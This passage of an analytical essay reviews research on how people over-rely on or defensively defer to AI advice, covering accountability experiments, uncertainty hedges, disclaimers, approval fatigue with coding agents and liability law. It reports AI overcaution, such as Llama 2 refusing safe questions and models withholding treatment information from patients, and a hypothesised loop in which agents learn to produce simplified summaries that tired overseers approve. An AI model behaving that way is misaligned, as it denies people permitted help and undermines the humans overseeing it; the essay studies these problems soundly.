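When the answer is a category instead of a dose, researchers can compare a person's first judgement, the AI's advice and the person's final judgement. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, use a scheme of this kind. It leaves out every case in which the first judgement matches the advice, because the person may have relied on the AI or simply reached the same conclusion. For the other cases, it uses two measures:

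Relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept / correct first answers that met wrong advice

Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected / wrong first answers that met correct advice

Both measures should ideally equal 1. Over-reliance is the share of correct first answers that a person gives up after wrong advice, which equals 1 minus relative self-reliance.

Suppose that a radiologist judges 100 test scans, sees the tool's advice on each and gives a final answer:

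| First judgement | AI's advice | Scans | Final judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 | Not scored |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | Kept the right answer on 9, gave it up on 3 |
| Wrong | Right | 8 | Corrected the answer on 6, kept the wrong one on 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Not scored |

Relative self-reliance is 9/12, or 75%, so the over-reliance score is 25%. Relative AI reliance is 6/8, also 75%. If the radiologist keeps the 72 answers that were right from the start, they finish with 87 correct answers, compared with 84 on their own and 80 for the tool. The scheme cannot detect whether, on the eight scans where both were wrong, the tool's agreement discouraged a second look that would have found the error.

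The two measures need to be read together. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people used two AI tools to decide whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The researchers had trained one tool on equal numbers of each disease and the other mostly on dengue, and showed participants equal numbers of right and wrong predictions from each. Participants kept 75% of their correct answers when the dengue-heavy tool gave wrong advice, but only 58% when the balanced tool did. However, they accepted the dengue-heavy tool's correct advice only 12% of the time, compared with 55% for the balanced tool, so they were mostly ignoring the dengue-heavy tool rather than judging its errors better.

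A scheme that asks for a first judgement also makes everyone look at the case, including the hurried radiologist who would normally skip the scan. The score therefore mainly reflects strong bias, and a hospital could get a reassuring result from radiologists who barely check unflagged scans on a busy night.

It also doesn't distinguish deference from defensive compliance. If the radiologist in the example gave up three correct answers, they may have changed their mind about one scan and still privately believed they were right about the other two. A confidential answer before the official report, like one a hospital could request before a sign-off, would show which scan the AI had persuaded them about and which two they had changed without being persuaded.

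### Making people answer for their checking

If people check too little because nobody will ask about it, they should check more when they know somebody will. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in a flight simulation in 2000. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than students who were not accountable. Accountability for tracking a target well or responding quickly did not bring the same benefit. This is consistent with people having limited attention, because someone who has to answer for their tracking has a reason to look at the gauges less.

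Professional pilots were harder to influence. In the glass-cockpit study, pilots who already felt accountable did better, but attempts to make pilots accountable had no significant effect. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes a similar link between felt accountability and checking among students and commercial pilots. Airline pilots already have passengers' lives and their own licences to think about, so an experimenter's request for an explanation may add little.

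Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students search for targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was either 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers had made accountable. The accountable students may have checked the less reliable aid more carefully or ignored it. Each combination of reliability and accountability had an average of only 13 students, so a few unusually careful people could also have affected the result.

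*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), a larger experiment on hiring, was less encouraging. In it, 93 people, mostly psychology students, used an AI dashboard to choose the five best of ten applicants for each of two jobs. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated one, and participants could discover this only by opening more detailed pages.

One group received basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to verify the ratings. A third read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. These were the results for the first job:

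| Instructions | Detailed pages visited | Correct applicants chosen, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 8.3 | 4.10 |
| Warned about errors | 15.2 | 4.39 |
| Told they were responsible | 10.5 | 4.16 |

Only the warning about errors significantly increased the number of detailed pages people opened, and neither instruction significantly improved their choices. For the second job, the warning again increased some kinds of checking, while the statement about responsibility did not. The experiment may have missed small benefits, because each group had only about 30 people and most already chose at least four of the right applicants.

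People in the responsibility group reported feeling more responsible than those in the basic group, with ratings of 3.50 and 2.64 out of 5. But both groups were rating the statement that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible under data protection law. Only the responsibility group's instructions had mentioned that law, so some people in that group may have agreed because they recognised it. Kupfer and colleagues also suggest that people in an experiment expect someone to evaluate them whatever the instructions say, which would make the basic group feel responsible too.

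*When humans stop thinking*, by Le and Kunz, reports six experiments with 1,370 people that varied how strict the duty to check was. In one, participants reviewed four AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop. Two of the posts contained mistakes, such as a claim that the shop was open around the clock. Some participants had to verify everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, who would review the posts. Others had to make only basic checks before the posts went straight to the client.

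People who felt less accountable scored higher for complacency, and those with higher scores accepted the false posts more often. The main analyses appear to rest on how accountable people felt, not on which instructions they received. A conscientious person might feel accountable and check well under either set of instructions, so these results are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the random assignment suggests. The stricter instructions also promised that a manager would check the posts afterwards, which could have encouraged some people to relax.

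Two other results help separate the patterns. In an experiment with promotional emails, Le and Kunz measured deference to the AI's supposed expertise separately from complacency. People who felt less accountable were more complacent but not more deferential. Accountability may therefore help the hurried radiologist more than the trusting one. In an experiment with refund requests, the link between low accountability and complacency was significant only when people had both a complicated procedure to follow and other urgent work. People with time to spare may check the AI's work well enough even when they don't expect to answer for it.

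Accountability can also change what people do without changing how accountable they say they are. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) describes an experiment, later published in *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins), in which 40 people managed resources alongside an AI agent. Half expected an interview about their decisions, and the rest believed that nobody was collecting data. Those who expected an interview shared more with the AI, but they did not rate themselves significantly better prepared to justify their decisions. Sharing resources is not the same as checking for errors, so the experiment provides little evidence about over-reliance.

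### When accountability improves judgement

In 1999, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed research on accountability and concluded that it makes people think more carefully only under certain conditions. People need to know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it. They should not know which answer their audience prefers, and they should expect that audience to judge how they reached the decision rather than its outcome. It also helps if the audience wants accuracy, knows the subject and has a legitimate reason to ask.

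Without these conditions, people held accountable tend to adopt their audience's view if they know it, which spares them the effort of working out their own. If they learn that they must explain a decision only after making it, they tend to look for arguments to support it. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, similarly note that accountability often increases effort, but that trying to anticipate a third party's preferences can make decisions worse.

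Wilkins objects that people at work usually know their audience, such as a manager. That need not be a problem, because a radiologist can know that the head of department will review a case without knowing which answer the head favours. It becomes a problem if the head has complained about overrides, or if everyone has read that juries punish radiologists who contradict a correct flag.

A hurried radiologist who knows in advance that someone will ask how they read each scan has a good reason to read it properly. In terms of the checking rule, they would now face some consequence for skipping the check even if no bleed turned up. This works only if they have enough time. Otherwise they may give other work less attention or, as with the sign-off box, learn to produce a convincing record.

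The effect on the trusting radiologist is harder to predict. Having to explain their reasoning might make them notice that their only reason for accepting the flag was that the tool raised it. But if they think the tool is an expert, "the AI found it" may seem a good enough explanation. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* warns that users may feel less responsible when they see a computer interface as a legitimate authority. Asking for explanations will probably change little unless the person asking refuses to accept the AI's output as a sufficient reason.

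Accountability to an audience that prefers agreement with the tool makes the frightened radiologist's problem worse. They already know what the scan shows, so more effort won't improve their judgement, and expecting questions gives them another reason to hide what they think. Reviewing the radiologist only after an override recreates the penalty for overruling the tool. If reviewers instead examine how carefully the radiologist read the scan, whatever the tool recommended and whatever the radiologist decided, overruling the tool carries no extra penalty, and in McLaughlin and Spiess's model the threshold for another scan stays at 10%.

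Le and Kunz's last experiment seems to contradict the advice to judge people on process. Participants handled a warranty claim with an AI-written letter that wrongly blamed the customer's power supply. Some expected their employer to judge them on whether they followed company procedures, regardless of the outcome, and others on the results. More complacent participants were also more inclined to accept wrong AI output if they expected to be judged on procedure, but there was no significant link among those who expected to be judged on results.

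"Process" means different things in the two findings. Lerner and Tetlock meant the quality of a person's reasoning, whereas Le and Kunz's participants had to show that they had followed set steps, which invites checklist compliance. At an average level of complacency, the two groups also did not differ significantly in how inclined they were to accept wrong output. The experiment therefore gives reason for caution about judging people by completed steps, but it is not good evidence for judging doctors by patient outcomes. A bad outcome doesn't always mean the doctor worked badly, since a radiologist can read a scan well and still miss a bleed.

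### Accountability is not the same as clarity

Most of these experiments varied how much people had to answer for, and not how clearly anyone had divided the work between them and the AI. The distinction matters because a boundary can be clear and undemanding. Le and Kunz's participants with the lighter duty knew exactly what their job was, namely to make a basic check and send the posts to the client. The studies that come closest to testing unclear responsibility varied several different things:

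| Study | What the researchers varied | Did they vary the clarity of the boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka, Mosier and Burdick; Shah and Bliss | Whether people had to answer for their performance and, in the older study, for which part of it | No |
| Le and Kunz | How strict the duty to check was | No, both duties were clear |
| Cymek, Jahn and Manzey | Whether one person or two monitored the automation | No, participants knew whether they shared the job |
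| The five radiologists reading chest X-rays | Whether the AI's result stayed on file | No |
| Victor, Tivesten and colleagues | How fully drivers learned what the car could not do | Partly, but all were in charge of the car |
| Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues | How precisely people had to instruct a program | Partly, but nobody had to check its work |
| Kupfer and colleagues | Whether instructions stated the duty to verify | Partly, but they also announced questions about people's reasoning |

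Kupfer and colleagues' experiment comes closest to a direct test for over-reliance, because one group read an explicit statement of its duty and another did not. The statement made no significant difference to checking. But even the group without the statement knew they were choosing the applicants, and they had no colleague or developer who might have been responsible for verifying the ratings. A closer test would give some people a real reason to think somebody else was checking the AI, as the radiologist has when both the developer and the hospital are involved.

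None of these experiments provides an equivalent test for defensive compliance, which would have to vary how certain people are about the blame they face while keeping its average severity the same. Suppose one radiologist knows that missing a flagged bleed will bring a personal penalty of 10, and another thinks it is equally likely to bring 20 or nothing. The average is the same, so McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts the same threshold of 5% for both. Uncertainty would make the second radiologist more defensive only if they disliked the gamble or assumed the penalty would be 20, which would lower the threshold to about 3%. If researchers promised one group lenient treatment and told the other nothing, they could not tell whether people were responding to the clarity of the promise or to its leniency.

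## How the AI's own behaviour moves the boundary

Even if a hospital's policy sets out who is responsible for what, the AI's output can shift that boundary from one case to the next. If the radiologist's tool writes "No bleed" about a scan, that suggests the check is finished, whereas "I'm not sure, but I can't see a bleed" leaves part of the check to the radiologist. A "Send report?" button makes the radiologist responsible for whatever the tool has written. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a frictionless interface, or a system that can't express uncertainty reliably, can make oversight seem unnecessary or impossible.

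### Stating uncertainty

Hedged answers can make people rely on an AI less. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four questions right and four wrong. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group (such as "I'm not sure, but") and impersonal for the other (such as "It's not clear, but").

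| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that could have been due to chance. But accuracy did not differ significantly between the two hedged groups, so the experiment doesn't establish that first-person wording works better. On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw hedged answers still did much worse than people who had no AI.

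The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue about whether an answer was wrong. The hedges may mainly have made people warier of the AI in general. When the AI was wrong and hedged in the first person, people got 52.0% of the questions right. When it was wrong and did not hedge, the same group got 43.6% right, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. These comparisons were exploratory. A system that hedged mainly when it was wrong should help more. Hedging on right answers can do harm, as in the impersonal group, where accuracy on the AI's right answers was 94.8% without a hedge and 83.1% with one.

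Kim and colleagues also asked people why they thought the AI expressed uncertainty. Of the 186 people who had seen hedges, 102 thought the AI could not answer the question properly, which is a good reason to check the answer. A few suspected the AI was protecting itself, and one wrote that it hedged "to absolve it of responsibility in the event it is wrong". Someone who reads a hedge that way has no reason to check that answer more carefully than any other.

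More detailed information about uncertainty can even reduce checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) adapted this experiment for 192 people and replaced the hedges with the model's own estimates of its uncertainty. One group saw a single score for each answer, another saw uncertain words highlighted, a third saw a diagram with a score for every step of the argument, and a fourth saw no estimates.

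People shown the diagram clicked on a source for 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people without estimates. They also searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34%. They did not agree with the AI more often, but they were less confident in their own answers. Highlighting words did not significantly change how much people checked, but it raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. None of the three formats improved accuracy.

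People seem to have relied on the diagram instead of checking the answers elsewhere. One person who used it said they had not verified the answers because the AI appeared "to summarize all key information". The diagram also set out arguments for and against each answer, and these may have reassured people more than the scores did. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because another analysis in the paper puts this group's rate of clicking on sources at only 12% to 20%.

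A simple confidence label can cause the same misunderstanding. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who used chatbots. One took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified", and concluded that they wouldn't need to check the answer themselves. In a later experiment, 5,151 people each judged one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of answers at an average of 3.77 when the chatbot expressed high confidence and 3.62 when it expressed low confidence. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62, so the chatbot's stated confidence affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right. Both effects were small, and the researchers did not measure whether anyone checked an answer.

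### Disclaimers and referrals

A disclaimer such as "I'm not a doctor" means users shouldn't treat the answer as professional advice. A referral leaves a professional to check the answer, but that professional may never learn that the AI gave any advice. Chatbots now seem to use far more referrals than disclaimers.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to language models released from 2022 to 2025. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The only 2022 model was GPT-3.5 Turbo, so that figure may reflect one company's choices.

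Sharma and colleagues also report that the share of answers about medical images with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. However, their results for the four individual 2025 models average about 10%, because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still added disclaimers to many answers. Models that diagnosed images more accurately tended to add fewer disclaimers (correlation −0.64). Adding fewer may be reasonable if errors are becoming rarer, but the researchers worry that users will mistake a fluent answer for a doctor's advice.

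They did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) counted referrals and disclaimers separately. The study gave 41 models 19 descriptions of people with mental health problems, each in three versions, as if from a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. Across 35,055 answers, 85% recommended a professional and 11% included a disclaimer. Another language model did the counting, and people who coded a sample found referrals in 74% of answers, compared with the model's 85%. Qwen 3.5 Plus included disclaimers in 91% of its answers, while 21 of the 41 models did so in fewer than 2%.

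The decline in disclaimers matters less if people ignore them. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer hard reasoning questions from a law school entrance test and estimate how many beans were in a jar. They answered alone, then again after seeing a language model's advice, which was sometimes wrong. A warning to verify the advice helped people decide when to follow it on the reasoning questions, but not on the bean estimates. The three measures in the study, including this warning, generally made people follow the AI less, whether it was right or wrong.

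Even weaker evidence comes from a review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, in which Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. They describe an experiment in which the standard notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, descriptions of where a system tends to fail helped people catch its errors. This makes sense because a warning on every answer can't show people which answer to check.

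Disclaimers may not protect the organisation much either. Blanchard and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its website's chatbot. The airline had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity. The correct information was available elsewhere on the site, but the tribunal did not expect the customer to have checked the chatbot's answer against it.

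### Asking for approval

AI agents can hand responsibility back to the user more directly by asking for permission. A coding agent, for example, may ask before it runs a command or changes a file, which gives the user a chance to stop a mistake before it does damage.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that asking users to approve an agent's actions often fails in practice. Users approve one request after another to keep the agent working and eventually stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. To judge a single request properly, they may need to follow the agent's plan, its earlier actions and the tools it has used, but agents generate this material faster than people can review it. Experienced programmers therefore take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes.

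The user also has a conflict of interest, because they want the agent to finish the task but, as its overseer, have to look for reasons to stop it. Refusing a request delays them immediately, while the harm from a bad approval may come later or fall on someone else. A radiologist who asks an agent to send out forty reports before the end of a shift has a strong reason to approve the fortieth without reading it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations give oversight to someone who does not benefit from the approval.

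*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws on earlier research, warns of a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train their models on them, the models may learn to produce confident, simplified summaries that tired users approve quickly. The paper does not show that this has happened.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't show over-reliance, because most requests may be harmless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 would cause damage, and two overseers each refuse 70. Both have an approval rate of 93%, but if one refuses all 20 damaging requests and the other refuses only two, the second has let through 18 damaging actions.

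To tell these overseers apart, an organisation has to know which requests were bad. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them. They also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complicated. A quick review can also reflect skill, so planted errors are better evidence. Both methods involve monitoring people at work, and the researchers warn that employers could use the data to judge workers' performance.

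Some people who approve more may be overseeing the agent in another way. In a separate 2026 analysis, Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped approving every step and started watching for signs of trouble. The figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

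### When caution protects the AI's maker

An AI system can't be sued, so if a needless caveat or refusal protects anyone, it protects the developer. It can affect the user much as a doctor's defensive decision affects a patient.

Anthropic addresses this problem in the constitution it published in January 2026, which describes how its Claude models should behave and which it uses to train them. Anthropic generally favours judgement over rigid rules, and gives the example of a rule that the model must always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even if that would not serve the person. It fears that a model trained on such a rule could come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself" than about the person's needs, and that this attitude could spread to other situations. That would be close to defensive compliance, but Anthropic presents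 it as a risk of training, not an experimental result. Anthropic also asks Claude to avoid needless caveats and refusals based on unlikely harms.

OpenAI has similar aims in its Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. The 2025 versions discourage excessive hedging and disclaimers, and say models should express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. They also say agents should weigh the risk of side effects, especially irreversible ones, against the disruption of pausing for confirmation. Anthropic's constitution likewise says a pause is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

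These documents describe what the companies want, which may differ from what their models do. Needless refusals were once easy to find. In 2023, Röttger and colleagues tested models on safe questions that resembled dangerous ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and Meta's Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. In the mental health study, 29 models also had to rate lists of treatments, and only one of 19,836 requests ended without a rating. In that case, Claude Fable 5 refused to rate medications for a patient with panic disorder, although the request came from a supposed clinician.

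Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 still recommended a professional in 96% of its answers to caregivers and patients, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in all of them. Most of the cases involved conditions such as major depression or schizophrenia, for which seeing a professional is good advice, so these rates don't prove that either model falls short of its maker's aims. Two cases, ordinary grief and everyday stress, would be a better test of needless referrals.

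The models also gave patients less information than they gave clinicians. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that US regulators have approved for binge-eating disorder. When asked only what they would recommend, the models mentioned it in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% of answers to caregivers and 18% of answers to patients. When asked about medication, they mentioned it in 91%, 83% and 79% of answers respectively. Patients were therefore unlikely to hear about the drug unless they knew to ask about medication.

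This looks like a model leaving the decision to a doctor who isn't part of the conversation, though other explanations are possible. The clinicians' versions named the diagnosis, while the others described the problem in everyday language, which may have given the models weaker evidence that the drug was suitable. Patients also can't prescribe the drug for themselves. Flathers and colleagues did not aim to judge which answers were right, and their results don't show why the models answered patients differently.

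Some caveats are worth keeping because they tell the reader about a specific danger. The models mentioned benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives, in 541 answers about generalised anxiety. In 539 of these, they warned about dependence, set a time limit or explained that the drugs were not a first choice. A referral is also reasonable when a safe answer depends on an examination or test that the AI can't carry out. Sharma and colleagues go further and recommend disclaimers on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. Adapting them is probably the more useful part, since general warnings seem to change behaviour so little.

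Fixed rules also have advantages. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that rules can be more predictable, easier to check and harder to manipulate than judgement, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Rules can also make it clearer where an agent's responsibility ends. If an agent always asks before it deletes a file, the user knows that the decision will be theirs. If the agent decides case by case, the user may wrongly assume that it would have asked. But a rule to ask before every small change will soon lead to approval fatigue, so such rules should cover only actions that are dangerous or hard to undo.

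## Which ways of dividing responsibility have been tested

Hospitals, lawmakers and software designers can also deliberately change how responsibility is divided, by naming who does each check, changing who is liable for mistakes, or redesigning how people work with the tool. Most tests of these remedies examined either defensive compliance or over-reliance, but not both. A change that makes a hurried radiologist check more carefully may also make a radiologist who is already afraid to disagree with the tool more afraid.

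### Naming who does each check

Naming one person for each check in a hospital should mainly reduce over-reliance, because nobody can then assume that someone else is doing it. In the simulated chemical plant, people checked the automation more when they worked alone than when they shared the job. They also had time to make those checks, and a hospital would have to provide that time too.

Many hospitals already have a rule of this type, which requires a second nurse to check certain drugs before the first nurse gives them. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses did one more than 90% of the time. But only 36 of the checks were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse told the second something that could steer the answer, such as the dose they had worked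 out. The required double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors.

Optional double checks were associated with fewer errors, though nurses may have chosen to do them when they had more time. The policy made clear who had to check, but it didn't ensure that the second nurse judged independently of the first. A radiologist who sees the AI's result before opening the scan is in much the same position as the second nurse.

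When one person is named as responsible, everyone also knows whom to blame. If the hospital makes one radiologist answer for every bleed the tool misses but doesn't reduce the workload of forty scans a night, the radiologist has a new reason to order needless scans. None of the monitoring experiments measured defensive choices, so the effect of naming someone on those choices is a guess. Some checks, such as watching for a slow decline in the tool's accuracy, suit a department better than whoever is on duty.

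### The American Medical Association's proposal

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants to divide legal responsibility as well as tasks. It published a framework on 29 October 2026 that builds on its earlier guidance about governing clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). The framework, which the AMA presents as a call for clear accountability, gives separate responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI tools. According to Vaidya, the AMA argues that doctors can't be the safeguard against harm when other people control so much of how a tool is built and installed.

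Bruce (2026) notes in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also criticises indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, in which one party agrees to cover the other's legal losses. A hospital that signs one may have to pay for a developer's mistake even if a court blames the developer. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted by Medical Brief, warned that the parties to a lawsuit over medical AI may blame each other, and may already have shifted liability between themselves by contract. A new division of duties would therefore change little for a hospital whose contracts still make it pay for the developer's mistakes.

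The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license American doctors. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told Law360 that the principles it has issued make the physician solely liable. He preferred to place responsibility on whoever is best placed to reduce the harm. In the radiologist's case, that would probably be the hospital if a new scanner had made the tool less accurate, and the radiologist if a visible bleed went unread. Cohen told Law360 that the federation's emphasis on physicians was surprising, and that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or install AI badly.

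About two weeks after publishing the framework, the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient, Bettelheim reports. Claims would go to the manufacturer or vendor instead. A hospital, insurer or vendor that required doctors to use a particular product would be responsible for any resulting harmful errors. The AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

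The case for protecting doctors from liability is strongest when they could not have found the error, for example because the tool used an outdated diagnosis that it never displayed. Suing the developer might then help prevent the next mistake, but suing the doctor would not. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* describes a brief in *JAMA Health Forum* that calls doctors' current position "no-win" because they are expected to rely on opaque tools and still be fully accountable. The brief warns that this strain could itself cause burnout and errors. Protection from liability might also make radiologists who fear being sued more willing to overrule an AI tool's flag.

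The worry is that it would remove a reason to check. In the earlier checking example, a check was worth 14 to someone who felt the whole loss, and took 5 in effort. Suppose concern for the patient makes a radiologist feel 30% of the loss, and fear of a lawsuit adds another 20 percentage points. The check is then worth 7, so the radiologist makes it. Without the fear of a lawsuit, it is worth 4.2, and the radiologist skips it. A colleague who felt 40% of the loss from concern for the patient alone would value the check at 5.6 and still make it.

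The effect of this protection depends largely on what "as intended" means. If it means following the tool's advice, doctors are protected when they agree with the AI but not when they override it, which would push them towards agreeing just as a penalty for contradicting it would. If it includes reading the scan independently, doctors who skip the reading lose the protection, so they still have a reason to check. But this second definition requires evidence that the doctor read the scan, and a ticked box would be poor evidence.

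Developers could respond defensively too. A company liable for missed bleeds but not for needless scans can protect itself by having its tool flag more scans, leaving the radiologist to deal with the false alarms.

### What happened when the law protected doctors

American states have changed their malpractice laws many times, so there is evidence, though none involving AI, on what doctors do when the threat of lawsuits falls. In 1996, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan compared the treatment of elderly heart patients in states that had and hadn't limited liability directly, such as by capping damages. Hospital spending fell by 5% to 9% after the reforms, with no substantial rise in deaths or complications. The drop is close to the 5% difference that Frakes and Gruber found among military patients.

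Laws that more closely resemble the AMA's shield had more disappointing results. Between 2003 and 2005, Texas, Georgia and South Carolina made it very hard to sue emergency doctors by requiring proof of gross negligence instead of ordinary negligence. Daniel Waxman and colleagues (2014) examined 3.8 million emergency visits by Medicare patients in these and neighbouring states. Doctors did not order significantly fewer CT or MRI scans in any of the three states, and they admitted about as many patients to hospital as before. The charge per visit fell by 3.6% in Georgia and didn't change significantly in the other two.

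The emergency doctors may not have trusted their new protection from lawsuits, or they may have ordered scans mostly for other reasons, such as habit or a dislike of being wrong. Either way, I would not expect liability protection for AI errors to change behaviour quickly.

 

The evidence is also divided on the opposite worry, that protected doctors become careless. Frakes and Gruber found no sign that patients who couldn't sue fared worse. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) studied five states that capped damages in the same period and found that preventable injuries in hospitals gradually became more common. A cap reduces the pressure on hospitals as well as doctors, so this increase doesn't show that individual doctors checked less.

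Non-punitive reporting removes the threat of punishment for people who report their own errors, but doesn't change the right to sue. Denmark introduced it for air traffic controllers in 2001, with a law that promised confidentiality and protection from sanctions. Reports rose from about 15 a year to 980 in the first year. The new system also covered less serious events, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but fear had evidently kept many controllers from reporting. The number of reports doesn't show whether controllers also handled aircraft less defensively. In a hospital, such reports would at least show which flags radiologists had accepted against their own judgement.

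### Slowing people down

Designers can add friction, a small obstacle that gives people time to think before they accept an AI's answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three kinds with 199 people who were choosing how to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These people followed fewer wrong suggestions than those who simply received the suggestion and an explanation, but they still followed many.

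Users gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. If a hospital let its staff choose the software, they would probably drop the features that add friction first.

Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read animals' X-rays with an AI tool, and some had to record a provisional answer before they saw its findings. Those who did agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. They may have become attached to their first answer. The doctors who listened to heart sounds deferred to a failing tool even though they had judged first, so the effect of recording an answer can differ between settings.

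Friction, such as a forced wait or a recorded first answer, mostly helps people who haven't looked at the case or thought about it. A radiologist who fears blame already has an opinion, and a thirty-second wait won't make it safer to express. Recording a first answer might add to the fear, since a lawyer could later ask why the radiologist changed it, or why they kept it when the tool disagreed. However, mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan twice.

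### Planted errors

Another way to keep people checking is to make errors less rare. Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener afterwards. A hospital could do the same with an AI tool by having it mark as clear a few scans known to contain bleeds.

Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) found that radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a breast-screening practice, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in one session, so that half the cases they saw had cancer, they missed 12%. They knew the second reading was a test, which may explain some of the improvement.

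In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people in laboratory searches catch rare targets afterwards. People in such experiments also tend to report more targets that aren't there. Both findings concern rare targets rather than rare AI errors, but the problems are similar, and participants in the spacecraft simulation who had seen their aid fail during training checked it more.

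Suppose the tool misses a bleed on one scan in 500 and a radiologist reads forty scans a night. The radiologist would see a real miss about once every twelve nights. Planting one miss a night would make misses roughly 13 times as common and add only a few minutes of reading. The hospital would have to withdraw each planted scan before anyone treated a patient because of it.

How the scores were used would matter as much. If missing a planted case led only to feedback, the radiologist would have a reason to look at the scan, but if the miss were recorded in their appraisal, the safest response would be to report a possible bleed whenever in doubt, which is another form of defensive compliance.

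### Explanations

An explanation of an AI's answer should help people see when it is wrong. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it can also make people hand over responsibility. In the experiment, 200 people judged whether each of twelve used cars was worth more than $15,000. They answered, saw an AI's recommendation and could then change their answer. For 102 of them, the screen also showed how much each feature of the car had pushed the AI towards its recommendation.

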